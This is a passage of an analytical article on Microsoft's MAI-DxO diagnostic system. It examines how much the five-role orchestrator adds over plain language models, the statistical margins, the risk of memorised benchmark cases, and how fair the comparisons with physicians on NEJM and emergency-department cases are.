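The invented IgG4 result is a bigger problem because it changed the ranking. Still, a normal level is realistic in Erdheim-Chester disease. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Case Report*, describe a 58-year-old woman with swollen legs, abdominal pain and abnormal tissue behind the abdominal cavity. Her IgG4 was also normal, and a biopsy revealed the disease. MAI-DxO's move from a normal blood test to a biopsy is therefore similar to what real doctors have done.

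Once MAI-DxO had named the disease, an automatic message asked it, "Are you quite sure about your diagnosis?" The message told it to consider other diseases and further tests that might confirm or rule out its answer. It was also to prefer questions and cheaper or less invasive tests, and not to repeat any. This check came before the final submission and gave no hint whether the answer was right. MAI-DxO ordered nothing more and repeated its diagnosis, which matched the published one. The preprint describes no similar reminder for the physicians.

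### Where the baseline went wrong

MAI-DxO succeeds in the transcript, but the same model might have succeeded without the roles. To find out, Nori and colleagues read a variety of cases in which MAI-DxO and plain o3 gave different answers. They found that o3 tended to stay with its first impression, while MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence and changed course. Their main example is a patient who drank hand sanitiser after being admitted to hospital for alcohol withdrawal.

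Plain o3 concluded that an antibiotic was poisoning the patient. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. It spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing meant the panel had to consider a poison encountered in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and the patient admitted drinking some. A test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, which the body produces when it breaks down isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient of some sanitisers. MAI-DxO got the diagnosis right for $795.

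The saving came from asking a good question early. The simulated patient helped by answering truthfully straight away, which a real patient in alcohol withdrawal might not do. But the suspicion alone would have justified the toxic alcohol test, which could have found the acetone even if the patient had denied everything.

The researchers picked this case to explain how the roles can help, so it can't show how often they do. The preprint describes no case in which plain o3 was right and MAI-DxO was wrong, though there may well have been some. With o3, the unconstrained panel correctly diagnosed only about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone. The researchers also didn't report removing one role at a time, so even a convincing example can't show whether a particular role, such as Dr. Challenger, made the difference.

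The scurvy case from the *Science* paper has the same limits, but it offers an unusual clue about memorisation. Its details closely match those of a patient in ConscienHealth's *Bachelor Scurvy, Bariatric Surgery, and Social Support* (2018), a blog post about a then-new NEJM case. He was a 64-year-old man who had gastric bypass surgery six years earlier and had been drinking six or seven glasses of alcohol a day. His legs were weak, he kept falling, and he had lost some teeth. The reference list of *Scurvy*, a medical review, identifies the NEJM article as Case 22-2018.

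If this is the same patient, plain GPT-5's mistake is easier to understand. Heavy drinking can damage nerves, and so can the vitamin deficiencies that sometimes follow a gastric bypass. GPT-5 pursued nerve damage and problems with the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as blood pressure. Both could plausibly make a man unsteady on his feet, but they don't explain bleeding gums.

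字母榜 uses this kind of mismatch to explain Dr. Challenger's job. If a diagnosis explains the weak legs but not the gums, the discussion has to continue. The article credits the five roles with MAI-DxO's success, but it does not show which role first suggested scurvy.

The answer to the 2018 case had been online for years, so GPT-5 may well have seen it in training. But the plain version still missed it, and both versions used the same model, so having read the answer can't by itself explain why only MAI-DxO got it right. The roles might have helped the model recall the published case, or connect the gums, the surgery and the diet from scratch. To tell which, researchers would need a case that the journal published after the model's training data ended.

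## How accurate was it on the NEJM cases, and how much did the panel of roles add?

MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases. GPT-5 with only the short baseline prompt got 78.9%, according to both 字母榜 and Antipov. That is 253 cases against 240, so the five roles added 13 correct diagnoses, or 4.3 percentage points.

Physicians with reference materials scored 36.1%. MAI-DxO beat them by 47.1 percentage points, and a single GPT-5 with a short prompt beat them by 42.8. The panel of roles thus added 4.3 points, less than a tenth of MAI-DxO's lead. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a physician who works on medical AI, also credits most of the performance to the underlying models.

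"The underlying model" is a loose label here because it covers everything that helped plain GPT-5 outscore a physician in this simulation, including any benefit from the Gatekeeper's tidy, made-up findings.

With spending limits, MAI-DxO scored 80.9% or 79.6%, according to Antipov, so even the tighter budget left it two cases ahead of plain GPT-5.

### The gain depends on the model

The split looks different with other models. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, gives NEJM scores for two more. The last column below is calculated from those scores.

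| Underlying model | Short prompt | With MAI-DxO | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 4.3 | a fifth |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 | about half |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 | about two-fifths |

The roles account for about two-thirds of the lead over physicians with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker Google model, and roughly 30% with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5, the main model in the study, nearly all of the lead comes from the model itself, but this isn't true of orchestration in general.

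Begeek's *DxO* (2026), an article on a French technology site, concludes that the raw strength of the model still matters most. Over the whole range that seems right, since Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five roles still trailed plain GPT-5 by about ten points. Among the strongest models it is less clear. Plain o3 scored 78.6% in the 2025 preprint, plain GPT-5 scored 78.9% and plain GPT-5.5 only 72%. With MAI-DxO, the same three models scored 81.9%, 83.2% and almost 87%. Accuracy rose steadily from one model to the next only with the orchestrator. (The 2025 and 2026 experiments may have differed in other ways, so a gap of a point or so between them means little.)

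GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but scored about seven points lower with the short prompt. *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the results held and even improved when Microsoft switched to GPT-5.5 without changing the orchestration. That is true of MAI-DxO's own score, but much of its larger gain over the baseline comes from the baseline being weaker.

Neither Blanco nor Сизов explains the drop. GPT-5.5 may commit to an answer too soon when the prompt gives it little guidance, or it may name diseases too broadly for the Judge. The short prompt did not hurt its accuracy everywhere, since it scored about 85% on the emergency cases with and without MAI-DxO.

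A gain over such a minimal prompt shows that some extra instruction helps, but not that the model needs five doctor roles and a debate. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that tells GPT-5.5 to keep a list of candidate diagnoses and look for evidence against the leading one might recover much of the 15 points. Comparing the panel with that longer prompt would be a better test of the roles' value than trying the panel on another model.

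Microsoft's researchers explained the small gain with GPT-5 differently. Сизов quotes them as saying that improvements naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. Some ceiling must exist, if only because the Judge occasionally marks a correct diagnosis wrong. But GPT-5.5 reached almost 87% with the same orchestration, so the ceiling is at least that high and GPT-5 had room to improve. The ceiling also can't explain why the roles removed half of GPT-5.5's errors but only a fifth of GPT-5's.

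### Thirteen cases and the margin of error

A score on 304 cases is an estimate of how the system would do on the much larger pool of cases like them. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n cases is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.832 × 0.168 / 304) ≈ 0.042

That is a margin of about four points either way, so MAI-DxO's accuracy on cases of this kind is plausibly between 79% and 87%. Its lead over physicians is far too large for this margin to matter, but its lead over plain GPT-5 is about the same size as the margin.

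Plain GPT-5's range runs from about 74% to 84%, which overlaps with MAI-DxO's. This overlap doesn't show that the gain could easily be luck, because the ranges are calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of cases, when both versions worked on the same 304. Both solved most of the easy cases and failed on many of the hardest, and cases where they had the same result don't help to tell them apart. A paired test looks only at the cases where one version was right and the other wrong.

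MAI-DxO got 13 more cases right than GPT-5, but different patterns of disagreement could produce that lead. MAI-DxO might have got 15 cases right that GPT-5 missed and missed two that GPT-5 got right, or those numbers might have been 40 and 27. If the roles made no real difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either system. The table shows how often chance alone would then give MAI-DxO a lead of at least 13 cases, for three hypothetical splits.

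| Only MAI-DxO right | Only GPT-5 right | Chance of a result this favourable by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 7 | 1% |
| 40 | 27 | 7% |

The 4.3-point gain is significant at the conventional 5% level on this one-sided test only if there were fewer than about 50 disagreements. 字母榜 and Antipov report the two scores but not the number of disagreements or a significance test, so we can't tell from their figures whether the gain is more than noise.

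Language models add another kind of noise. GPT-5 can solve a case on one run and miss it on the next, so the results on a few of the 13 cases could change if the researchers ran everything again. Averaging over several runs of each version would reduce this noise.

### What the preprint's significance test found

The 2025 preprint does report a paired test, for the models of that time. Nori and colleagues found that plain o3 got 78.6% of the NEJM cases right and the unconstrained MAI-DxO got 81.9%, a gain of 3.3 points, or ten cases. The ensemble of several panels got 85.5%. The 80% in the preprint's abstract is for a budgeted version, which solved only four more cases than plain o3. Its main advantage was much lower spending on diagnostic tests.

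The researchers checked the gains with a one-sided paired permutation test, which starts by assuming that the orchestrator makes no difference. If that is true, the labels "o3" and "MAI-DxO" can be swapped between the two results on any case. For each case, a computer decides at random, with even odds, whether to swap them, and then it recalculates the overall difference in accuracy. In this study it repeated the process 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a gain at least as large as the real one. Because the test is one-sided, it counts only gains in MAI-DxO's favour, which makes it easier to pass than a test that also counts equally large losses.

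For every model except o3 and o4-mini, the unconstrained MAI-DxO's accuracy gain had a p-value below 0.005, meaning that fewer than 50 of the 10,000 shuffles matched it. For those two, the accuracy gain was not statistically significant, although the saving on tests was. Nori and colleagues therefore could not show that the roles improved accuracy with the strongest model then available in the configuration closest to the one behind the 2026 headline.

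The roles may still have helped o3, because a real improvement of three points is hard to detect with 304 cases. But GPT-5's gain in 2026 was only three cases larger than o3's, which was not statistically significant, so GPT-5's gain may not be significant either.

With o3, the ensemble made 21 more correct diagnoses than the plain model, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.005). The roles may not account for all of this gain, because the ensemble also gets several attempts at each case. Plain o3 might improve too if it could work through each case several times and choose among its answers. Giving both versions the same number of attempts would separate the benefit of the roles from the benefit of repeated attempts.

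The results from other models are better evidence that the roles help. Nori and colleagues tested 15 models from six families, including Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama, and report an average gain of 11 points, with the largest gains among the weaker models. They describe the improvement as consistent across all "sufficiently capable" models. Gains across so many other models make it easier to believe that the weak o3 result reflects a small real effect.

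Their explanation for the pattern is plausible. With the short prompt, weaker models tended to consider too few diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. Nori and colleagues call this a false economy. The roles make such a model keep three candidate diseases and look for tests that distinguish them. A stronger model already does much of this without the roles, so the roles add less. This doesn't easily explain GPT-5.5's result, unless it is a strong model that happened to do badly with the short prompt.

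### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The preprint's main safeguard against memorisation was a hidden set of 56 newer cases, on which the o3 version of MAI-DxO scored 83.9%. If that was the same configuration that scored 81.9% overall, it scored about 81.5% on the 248 older cases, so it did no worse on the newer ones.

The check is fairly imprecise, though, because with 56 cases in one group and 248 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. A collapse in accuracy on new cases is very unlikely given these results, but the comparison could easily miss a five-point gain from memorization on the old ones. The newer cases may also have been easier, which could hide some loss of accuracy from not having seen the answers.

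The preprint's statement that most of the hidden cases are newer than the models' training data can't be true for every model in it. The NEJM numbers its cases within each year, and the newest one when the preprint came out was Case 18-2025. At most 18 of the 56 hidden cases can therefore date from 2025, so at least 38 are from 2024. Roboflow's *Gemini 2.5 Flash vs GPT-5.5*, a comparison page from a computer vision company, says that Gemini 2.5 Flash's training knowledge extends to January 2025. At least two-thirds of the hidden cases were old enough that they could have been in that model's training data.

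Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are also a good reason not to worry too much that the cases were in the models' training data. Nearly all of the cases predate the end of its training data, yet with the short prompt it missed more than half of them. Either the journal's paywall kept them out of the training data, or training on them did not help much. A larger model could retain more of its training data, so this result is only partly reassuring about GPT-5.

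GPT-5.5's results also suggest that recall wasn't driving the scores. OpenAI released it in April 2026, and it presumably learned from later data than GPT-5 did, so recall should have helped it at least as much. But it did worse than GPT-5 with the short prompt.

The safeguard no longer works with newer models. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs GPT-5.5* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash's knowledge cutoff as January 2026, which is later than every case in the preprint's collection.

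The instant-answer configuration allows a more direct check, because a case's opening sentences rarely contain enough to identify a rare disease. If a model still did much better on old cases than on cases published after its training, it would probably have memorized the old ones.

Researchers could also keep testing on new cases as the journal prints them, as Microsoft did with the Erdheim-Chester case on its publication day, but this would be slow. The journal prints about three dozen cases a year, so after a full year of testing, a score near 83% would still have a margin of error of about 12 points, and the models would have changed again by then.

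Memorisation is mainly a concern for the comparison with physicians, because GPT-5 had the same chance of recalling each case with or without the roles.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

Antipov reported that, as of 24 October 2026, there was no independent replication and all 15 authors owned shares in Microsoft. The lack of replication is unsurprising for the *Science* version, which had been published two days earlier, but the preprint had been out for 16 months.

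The released code makes part of the checking much easier. On their project page, Nori and colleagues suggest asking a coding agent to run SDBench on a chosen model. Anyone with a licence for the NEJM cases and a budget for model fees can therefore check whether plain GPT-5 scores about 79%, the result behind most of the lead over physicians.

The 4.3 points from the roles are harder to check. Blanco lists the Gatekeeper, the Judge and the cost-estimation code among the parts that Microsoft would release, and the project page links to the code for the baseline agent. Neither includes the orchestrator. Outsiders could rebuild the five roles from the published description, but if their version added only one point, they would not know whether the weakness was in the roles or in their own wording. If Microsoft released case-by-case results, anyone could count the cases on which GPT-5 and MAI-DxO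 differed and run the paired test in a few minutes.

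## How were the physicians tested, and is the comparison fair?

According to 字母榜, the physicians in the *Science* study were generalists, mostly from general practice and general internal medicine, and each worked alone. On the NEJM cases, they got 22.3% right from memory and 36.1% right with reference materials. MAI-DxO got 83.2% right.

MAI-DxO's lead over doctors depends heavily on which group of doctors it is compared with. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) puts its accuracy at up to 3.7 times that of doctors. That ratio is based on the closed-book group, who could not look things up, and it falls to 2.3 against the open-book group, who could. The open-book group is the better comparison because doctors look things up in practice.

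### The doctors in the 2025 preprint

The preprint has more detail about its physicians. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practising in the US or the UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, and all of them worked closed-book. Their median experience was 12 years, and the middle half had between 6 and 24 years.

Each doctor worked through the hidden cases in random order. The researchers set no limit on time or tests, but they asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study period and didn't tell them whether their diagnoses were right. The doctors averaged 36 cases each, which produced 764 diagnoses, or nearly 14 for every case. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

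The 21 physicians got 19.9% right on average, close to the closed-book score in the *Science* study. The best got 41%, though some of that may be luck because it is the highest of 21 scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already a year old, got 49.3% with the short baseline prompt.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, a commentary on the BMJ's blog site, object that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. For a gap this wide, the number matters less than it seems. Suppose that individual doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of 21 doctors then has a margin of error of about

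1.96 × 10 / √21 ≈ 4.3 points

The choice of 56 cases adds several more points of uncertainty, but the preprint's gap was about 60 points. A study with 200 such doctors would measure their average more precisely and would almost certainly still find a large gap. It would not show how cardiologists or hospital teams perform, which is the more serious limit on a broad conclusion.

### What could the open-book physicians look up?

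The 2025 ban on search engines, meant to keep doctors from finding the published cases, also covered language models and all other online medical information. The researchers worried that AI summaries on search pages might give hints, and they wanted to measure what the doctors could do without a chatbot's help.

The most obvious weakness of the first study was that it limited the resources doctors could use. Carvalho and colleagues list textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback among those the doctors lacked. Microsoft's own team acknowledged that the lack of textbooks, coworkers and generative AI could have lowered the doctors' scores, Fortune (2025) reported.

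The *Science* study partly addresses this objection by including an open-book group. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, reference materials raised doctors' scores by 13.8 points, about three times what the five roles added to GPT-5's score. So the critics were right that the ban mattered. Lifting it reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 60.9 points to 47.1.

It is less clear whether the open-book doctors could use AI. Lapid and 박 both describe their resources as textbooks and the internet, and neither mentions AI tools. The doctors' score of 36% suggests that they used little or no AI. Plain GPT-5 got 78.9% of the cases right with only a short prompt, so doctors who had given their findings to a good chatbot and taken its suggestions seriously should have scored much higher.

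If that is right, the study compares MAI-DxO with a doctor who has the tools of about 2020. That is a sensible way to measure the difference between people and software, but it is less useful to a hospital in 2026, whose doctors may already use a chatbot. The hospital would want to know how much MAI-DxO adds for a doctor who already uses one, and the difference could be small.

Internet access also brings back the researchers' original worry, that a doctor could find the published article and copy the answer. The opening of a case can be distinctive. For example, there can't be many published reports of a 52-year-old man in Argentina with failing lungs and a very high proportion of red cells. But any copying would have raised the doctors' open-book score, so it can't explain why they did so much worse than MAI-DxO.

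### 56 cases against 304

The researchers scored the physicians on the 56 hidden cases, while MAI-DxO's headline score covers all 304. If the 56 were unusually hard, the physicians would look worse than they are.

The preprint suggests that comparing the system's score on the full set with the physicians' score on 56 cases slightly understated the system's lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. When both were scored on the same 56 cases, the o3 version led the 2025 physicians by 64 points, compared with 62 when its score came from the full set.

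This check isn't perfect, because a case that is easy for a language model may be hard for a doctor. A run of very rare diseases in 2024 and 2025 could have defeated generalists without troubling o3. But the effect would have to be enormous. For the open-book physicians to match MAI-DxO over all 304 cases, they would have to get

(0.832 × 304 − 0.361 × 56) / 248 ≈ 94%

of the other 248 cases right. Nobody would expect that from doctors who got 36% of the newest ones.

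There is also a practical reason for the smaller set. At 11.8 minutes a case, all 304 would take one doctor about 60 hours.

### Generalists working alone

The strongest objection is about who the doctors were. 박 reports TechCrunch's point that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also warns that the doctors "weren't specialists working together on difficult cases".

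Nori and colleagues say they chose generalists because the diagnoses in the NEJM cases are so varied. A cardiologist, for example, would have no particular advantage with a newborn whose tumour lowers blood sugar. The researchers could have sent each case to a specialist in the right field, but that would have given away part of the answer, because a haematologist who received a case would know that somebody suspected a blood disease.

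SDBench doesn't let generalists refer patients, which is an important part of their job. A participant can only ask a question, order a test or name a disease. A family doctor who correctly decides that a patient needs to see a haematologist this week has to guess the exact disease instead, and the Judge marks that guess.

The researchers largely accept the objection. In the preprint, they write that medicine is too vast for any one person to master and that it is unrealistic to expect a single doctor to handle the full range of these cases. They argue that a language model fits neither category of doctor because it combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. They ask whether it should be compared with an individual physician or with a full team like a hospital's, and leave the question open.

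They also suggest that the gains could matter most to clinicians in remote or under-resourced places. This is the best defence of the comparison, because if the nearest specialist is a day's travel away, the realistic alternative to MAI-DxO is a generalist working alone. But such a clinic may not have an MRI scanner or a laboratory that can test for a BRAF mutation. Nori and colleagues list the local availability of tests among the factors a practical system would have to account for.

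Some arithmetic shows how much a team might change the result. Suppose several open-book generalists work on each case separately, and the team succeeds whenever at least one of them has the right answer. If every doctor has a 36.1% chance on every case, and their successes are independent, a team of n doctors succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.361)^n

Assuming that doctors' results are independent overstates a team's advantage, because some cases are hard for everyone. At the other extreme, half the cases might be impossible for any generalist, while each doctor has a 72.2% chance of solving each of the others. One doctor would still average 36.1%, but a team would gain much less than if their results were independent.

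| Doctors in the team | All cases equally hard | Half the cases impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 74% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 50% |

A team of five beats MAI-DxO's 83% in the first column but falls far short of it in the second. Both columns assume that the team always recognises the right answer when one member suggests it, which real teams don't always do. They also leave out specialists and what doctors can learn from each other in discussion.

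The researchers could narrow this range without recruiting anyone. The preprint has a chart of case-by-case scores for each physician who did ten or more of the 56 cases. Using that data, they could repeatedly pick five doctors at random and count how often at least one was right. This would give a rough upper limit for a team of closed-book generalists who simply pooled their answers. Testing a team with specialists would take a new study.

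### A chat window and no patient

A doctor usually learns a lot about a patient before asking anything. The man with scurvy would have walked in unsteadily, perhaps with visible bruises and gaps in his teeth. In a chat window, the doctor sees only the opening sentences and has to ask for everything else, which is no disadvantage for a language model that works only with text.

As Nori and colleagues note in the preprint, the physicians took part in the same way as the AI systems, with the same opening and the same Gatekeeper. This removes some possible biases, but the shared rules took more away from the doctors, who would normally also have the patient's electronic records and a colleague to consult. The preprint mentions both restrictions as limitations.

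The developers also had more opportunity than the physicians to learn how the benchmark works. They could compare designs on the 248 older cases. The physicians got no feedback, so a doctor who asked too few questions in the first case would not have found out by the thirtieth. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because plain GPT-5 also far outscored the physicians, using a prompt of a few lines that nobody had tuned on the older cases.

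The physicians in the study may also have put in less effort than they would with a real patient. The 2025 physicians made 13.8 requests per case in 11.8 minutes, or one every 51 seconds, including the time to read the reply and type the next request. The woman with Erdheim-Chester disease had an MRI a week after her CT scan, so her real doctors had days to think. The physicians in the study had no patient to harm, and they had been asked to get through as many cases as they could.

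There is some evidence that a more thorough investigation would have helped the physicians. Those who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was loose. This could mean that more testing leads to more correct diagnoses, or just that the better doctors knew which expensive tests to order.

More effort from the physicians seems unlikely to close a gap of 47 points, since a generalist may never have seen many of these diseases. But it could plausibly raise their score by several points, and the study has no way of measuring that effect. A simple check would be to pay some physicians for each correct diagnosis, give them a whole day for three or four cases, and see how far their score rises.

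The researchers accept that the comparison doesn't show that MAI-DxO is better than specialists, teams or doctors in real practice, and in the preprint they call the physician scores a "first-order approximation". The same problem affects much of the field. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists studies that compare physicians with AI on clinical reasoning and notes that most of them use simulated cases and structured narratives. It adds that such results do not establish safety or effectiveness in patient care.

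### Who asked more questions?

The 2025 physicians asked an average of 6.6 questions per case. In the preprint's Erdheim-Chester transcript, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions before it ordered its first test. That is only one case, so the usual difference may be larger or smaller.

Questions matter because a test usually checks for something the doctor already suspects, while a broad interview can turn up a disease the doctor hadn't considered. A doctor is unlikely to order a vitamin C test for a man who keeps falling over without first learning about his gums, his surgery or his diet. In the preprint's hand sanitiser case, one question about drinking it led MAI-DxO to the right test, while plain o3 ordered a brain scan.

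Suppose, as an invented example, that each question has a 5% chance of uncovering the decisive clue. The chance of having found it after q questions is 1 − 0.95^q, which is about 29% after 6.6 questions and 54% after 15. The difference shrinks if the doctor asks better questions. If each of the doctor's questions has a 10% chance, 6.6 questions find the clue 50% of the time. Experienced doctors try to ask the most useful questions first, so the real effect is probably smaller than in the first calculation.

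MAI-DxO's questions were also broad. One of the 15 asks about nine symptoms, from chest pain to changes in bowel habits, and the Gatekeeper answered the whole list at once, accurately and in clinical language. The benchmark charges one flat fee for an unbroken series of questions, so 15 cost no more than five, but the physicians had to type theirs one at a time.

In a clinic, time would limit this kind of interview. At the 2025 physicians' pace of 51 seconds per request, 15 questions would take about 13 minutes, longer than those physicians spent on a whole case. A real patient would probably need longer, because people hesitate, misremember and go off topic. Someone who is breathless may not manage 15 answers. The doctor also has to examine the patient and explain what happens next, often while other patients wait.

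The physicians may therefore have kept their interviews short out of professional habit, even though the test had no time limit. If so, and if the transcript is typical, part of MAI-DxO's lead comes from asking more questions rather than from better medical reasoning. That is still an advantage for software, which can keep asking questions without taking a doctor's time. But a clinic could get some of the same benefit from a good questionnaire, or from a nurse who has half an hour to interview the patient.

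Two experiments would show how much of the lead comes from the questions. In one, the researchers would limit MAI-DxO to six or seven questions per case. In the other, they would give physicians all the answers MAI-DxO had collected before asking for a diagnosis. If the physicians' accuracy then rose from 36% to, say, 60%, about half of the gap would come from the information MAI-DxO gathered. If their accuracy hardly changed, the gap would come mainly from what the model knows and how it interprets the findings. The preprint reports neither experiment, but the second would need only saved transcripts and a few hours of each physician's time.

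## Did the advantage hold on emergency department cases?

MAI-DxO's advantage held on the emergency cases, but it was smaller. The system correctly diagnosed 80.3% of the 325 cases, compared with 46.8% for the physicians. Microsoft described it as 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors, according to IT之家. The gap was 33.5 percentage points, down from 47.1 on the NEJM cases against physicians with reference materials.

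### Why the NEJM cases were not enough

Rare diseases are typical of the NEJM collection, so a diagnostician who always suspects one could do well there and badly almost everywhere else. Suppose a rare disease and a common one cause the same symptoms, and the rare one is the answer in eight out of ten teaching cases with those symptoms but in only one out of a thousand emergency patients. A diagnostician who always named the rare disease would get 80% of the teaching cases right but diagnose almost none of the emergency patients correctly.

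The NEJM articles also make diagnosis easier than ordinary hospital records do. The people who write them know the answer and are writing for readers who want to work it out, so they include the clues that matter. Hospital staff write records to help them treat the patient, and these can be repetitive, incomplete or full of details irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The emergency result is good evidence that MAI-DxO doesn't only look for rare diseases. It also makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the system's lead, because access to the hospital records is restricted, whereas an NEJM diagnosis can appear in a blog post.

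### From a hospital record to a simulated patient

The records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, the Beth Israel Deaconess database. According to PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes it, the database includes vital signs, checks of patients' medicines, and information from triage, the quick assessment, usually by a nurse, that decides who needs care first. These are mostly short entries in tables. A patient number links them to the same person's records in MIMIC-IV, the larger database of hospital care.

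The Microsoft researchers turned these records into a dataset called MIMIC-IV-Ext-SDBench. Nori and colleagues describe its cases as "closer in form to discharge summaries" than the NEJM articles are. A hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for the next doctor when a patient leaves, usually covering the original complaint, examination, test results, treatment and final diagnosis. The emergency tables alone don't contain enough for such a summary, so the researchers probably drew on the linked hospital records too.

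The encounter then follows the same rules as an NEJM case, but discharge summaries create a problem for the Gatekeeper because they describe treatment, which can reveal the diagnosis doctors suspected. If doctors gave a breathless patient a blood thinner on the first evening, for example, they probably suspected a clot in the lungs. A player who asks which medicines the patient takes should hear about those taken at home, not a drug the hospital has just started. The researchers don't explain on the project page how they handled this, and the preprint's review of 508 Gatekeeper replies doesn't show it either, because the preprint had no emergency cases. Such a leak would help physicians as well as MAI-DxO.

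### What is missing from the published accounts

The 33.5-point lead is hard to interpret because 字母榜, EconoTimes and IT之家 don't say whether the physicians could use reference materials on the emergency cases, how many doctors took part, or how many of the 325 cases those doctors saw. They also give no score for GPT-5 with the short prompt and no separate costs for the emergency cases. The project page doesn't give the rules for choosing the patients, the method for establishing each reference diagnosis, or the number of cases in the training, validation and test sets.

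The missing GPT-5 score matters most for judging the orchestrator. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the five roles, so they seem to have added nothing to its accuracy on these cases. Plain GPT-5.5 also scored about five points higher than the GPT-5 version of MAI-DxO behind the headline.

This contrasts sharply with the NEJM cases, where the same orchestrator raised GPT-5.5's score by about 15 points. Perhaps the roles help mainly when the obvious diagnosis is wrong. In a teaching case, the obvious diagnosis is often misleading, so Dr. Challenger has an error to find. But when a patient with a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray does have pneumonia, arguing against that diagnosis is mostly a waste of time.

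Another possibility is that 85% is close to the highest score anyone could get on this set. Ordinary records may not contain enough information to settle every diagnosis, and some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong.

### A smaller gap

How much the gap narrowed depends on whether the emergency physicians could look things up. If they could, they should be compared with the open-book physicians on the NEJM cases. Otherwise, they should be compared with the closed-book group, and by that comparison the gap narrowed twice as much.

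| If the emergency physicians were | Physicians on NEJM cases | Physicians on emergency cases | Gap on NEJM cases | Gap on emergency cases | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book | 36.1% | 46.8% | 47.1 points | 33.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Closed-book | 22.3% | 46.8% | 60.9 points | 33.5 points | 27.4 points |

In both rows, most of the change comes from the physicians doing better. MAI-DxO's score fell by only 2.9 points. The physicians probably did better because the emergency cases involve more familiar diseases, so a generalist's gaps in knowledge about rare disorders matter less. If that is right, MAI-DxO's lead should shrink further as the cases become more routine.

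But easier cases should have raised MAI-DxO's score too, and it fell slightly, which suggests that the two sets differ in more than difficulty. Mistakes and ambiguities in the reference diagnoses could explain both the lower score and some of the narrowing of the gap. Suppose that neither MAI-DxO nor the physicians could reasonably reach the reference diagnosis in 10% of the emergency cases. On the other 90%, MAI-DxO would have scored about 89% (80.3% / 0.9) and the physicians 52%, a gap of 37 points instead of 33.5.

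Chance may account for some of the narrowing too. MAI-DxO's scores on the two sets each have a margin of error of a little over four points. If the physicians' scores each have a margin of ten points, which would be plausible for a few dozen cases, the margin on the change in the gap is

√(4.2² + 4.3² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 15 points

That is more than the 13.6 points in the open-book row. The lead on the emergency cases is much safer because its margin, under the same assumptions, is about 11 points.

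The trend from hard cases to ordinary ones is therefore uncertain. To measure it, the researchers would need cases of varying difficulty from the same kind of record, with the same doctors working under the same conditions.

### Were the doctors right for these cases?

A score of 47% is surprisingly low for patients whom EconoTimes calls "more typical". It probably reflects a combination of difficult patients, an unfamiliar chat window and having to name a specific disease when a working diagnosis would normally be enough. It is less likely to mean that emergency departments send most of their patients on with the wrong diagnosis.

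The choice of doctors may also have contributed. The researchers' reason for using generalists on the NEJM cases doesn't apply here, because emergency medicine is its own specialty and its doctors see this mix of patients every shift. They would be the obvious comparison for MAI-DxO on emergency records.

Emergency specialists could narrow the 33.5-point gap, especially if much of the difficulty lies in knowing which questions to ask first, but they might not close it.

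### Patients who were probably all admitted

Microsoft's announcement, as IT之家 reports it, describes the cases as common visits to US emergency departments. But the patients were probably all ill enough for the hospital to keep them, since a case that resembles a discharge summary most likely comes from a hospital stay. The word "admission" doesn't prove this, because *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (2023), the page for a 100-patient sample of the database, uses "admissions" for all of the full database's more than 400,000 emergency visits, including those of people who went home.

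Most people who visit an American emergency department go home. They have sprained ankles, minor infections, or pains that pass without anyone finding the cause. If the 325 cases exclude these people, "typical" means typical of hospital patients, and the lead over physicians could be much smaller across all visitors. Suppose one visitor in five is admitted, and MAI-DxO and physicians do equally well on the rest. The overall lead would be 0.2 × 33.5, or about 7 points. We can't tell from the study how MAI-DxO handles the patients who go home, and a system that searches aggressively for disease might raise false alarms among them.

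The records end in 2019, so none of the patients had Covid-19. Physicians who took the test in the 2020s had learned to consider Covid-19 in almost anyone with a fever and low oxygen. Hospitals other than Beth Israel Deaconess also see different mixes of patients and keep records differently.

### An answer written afterwards

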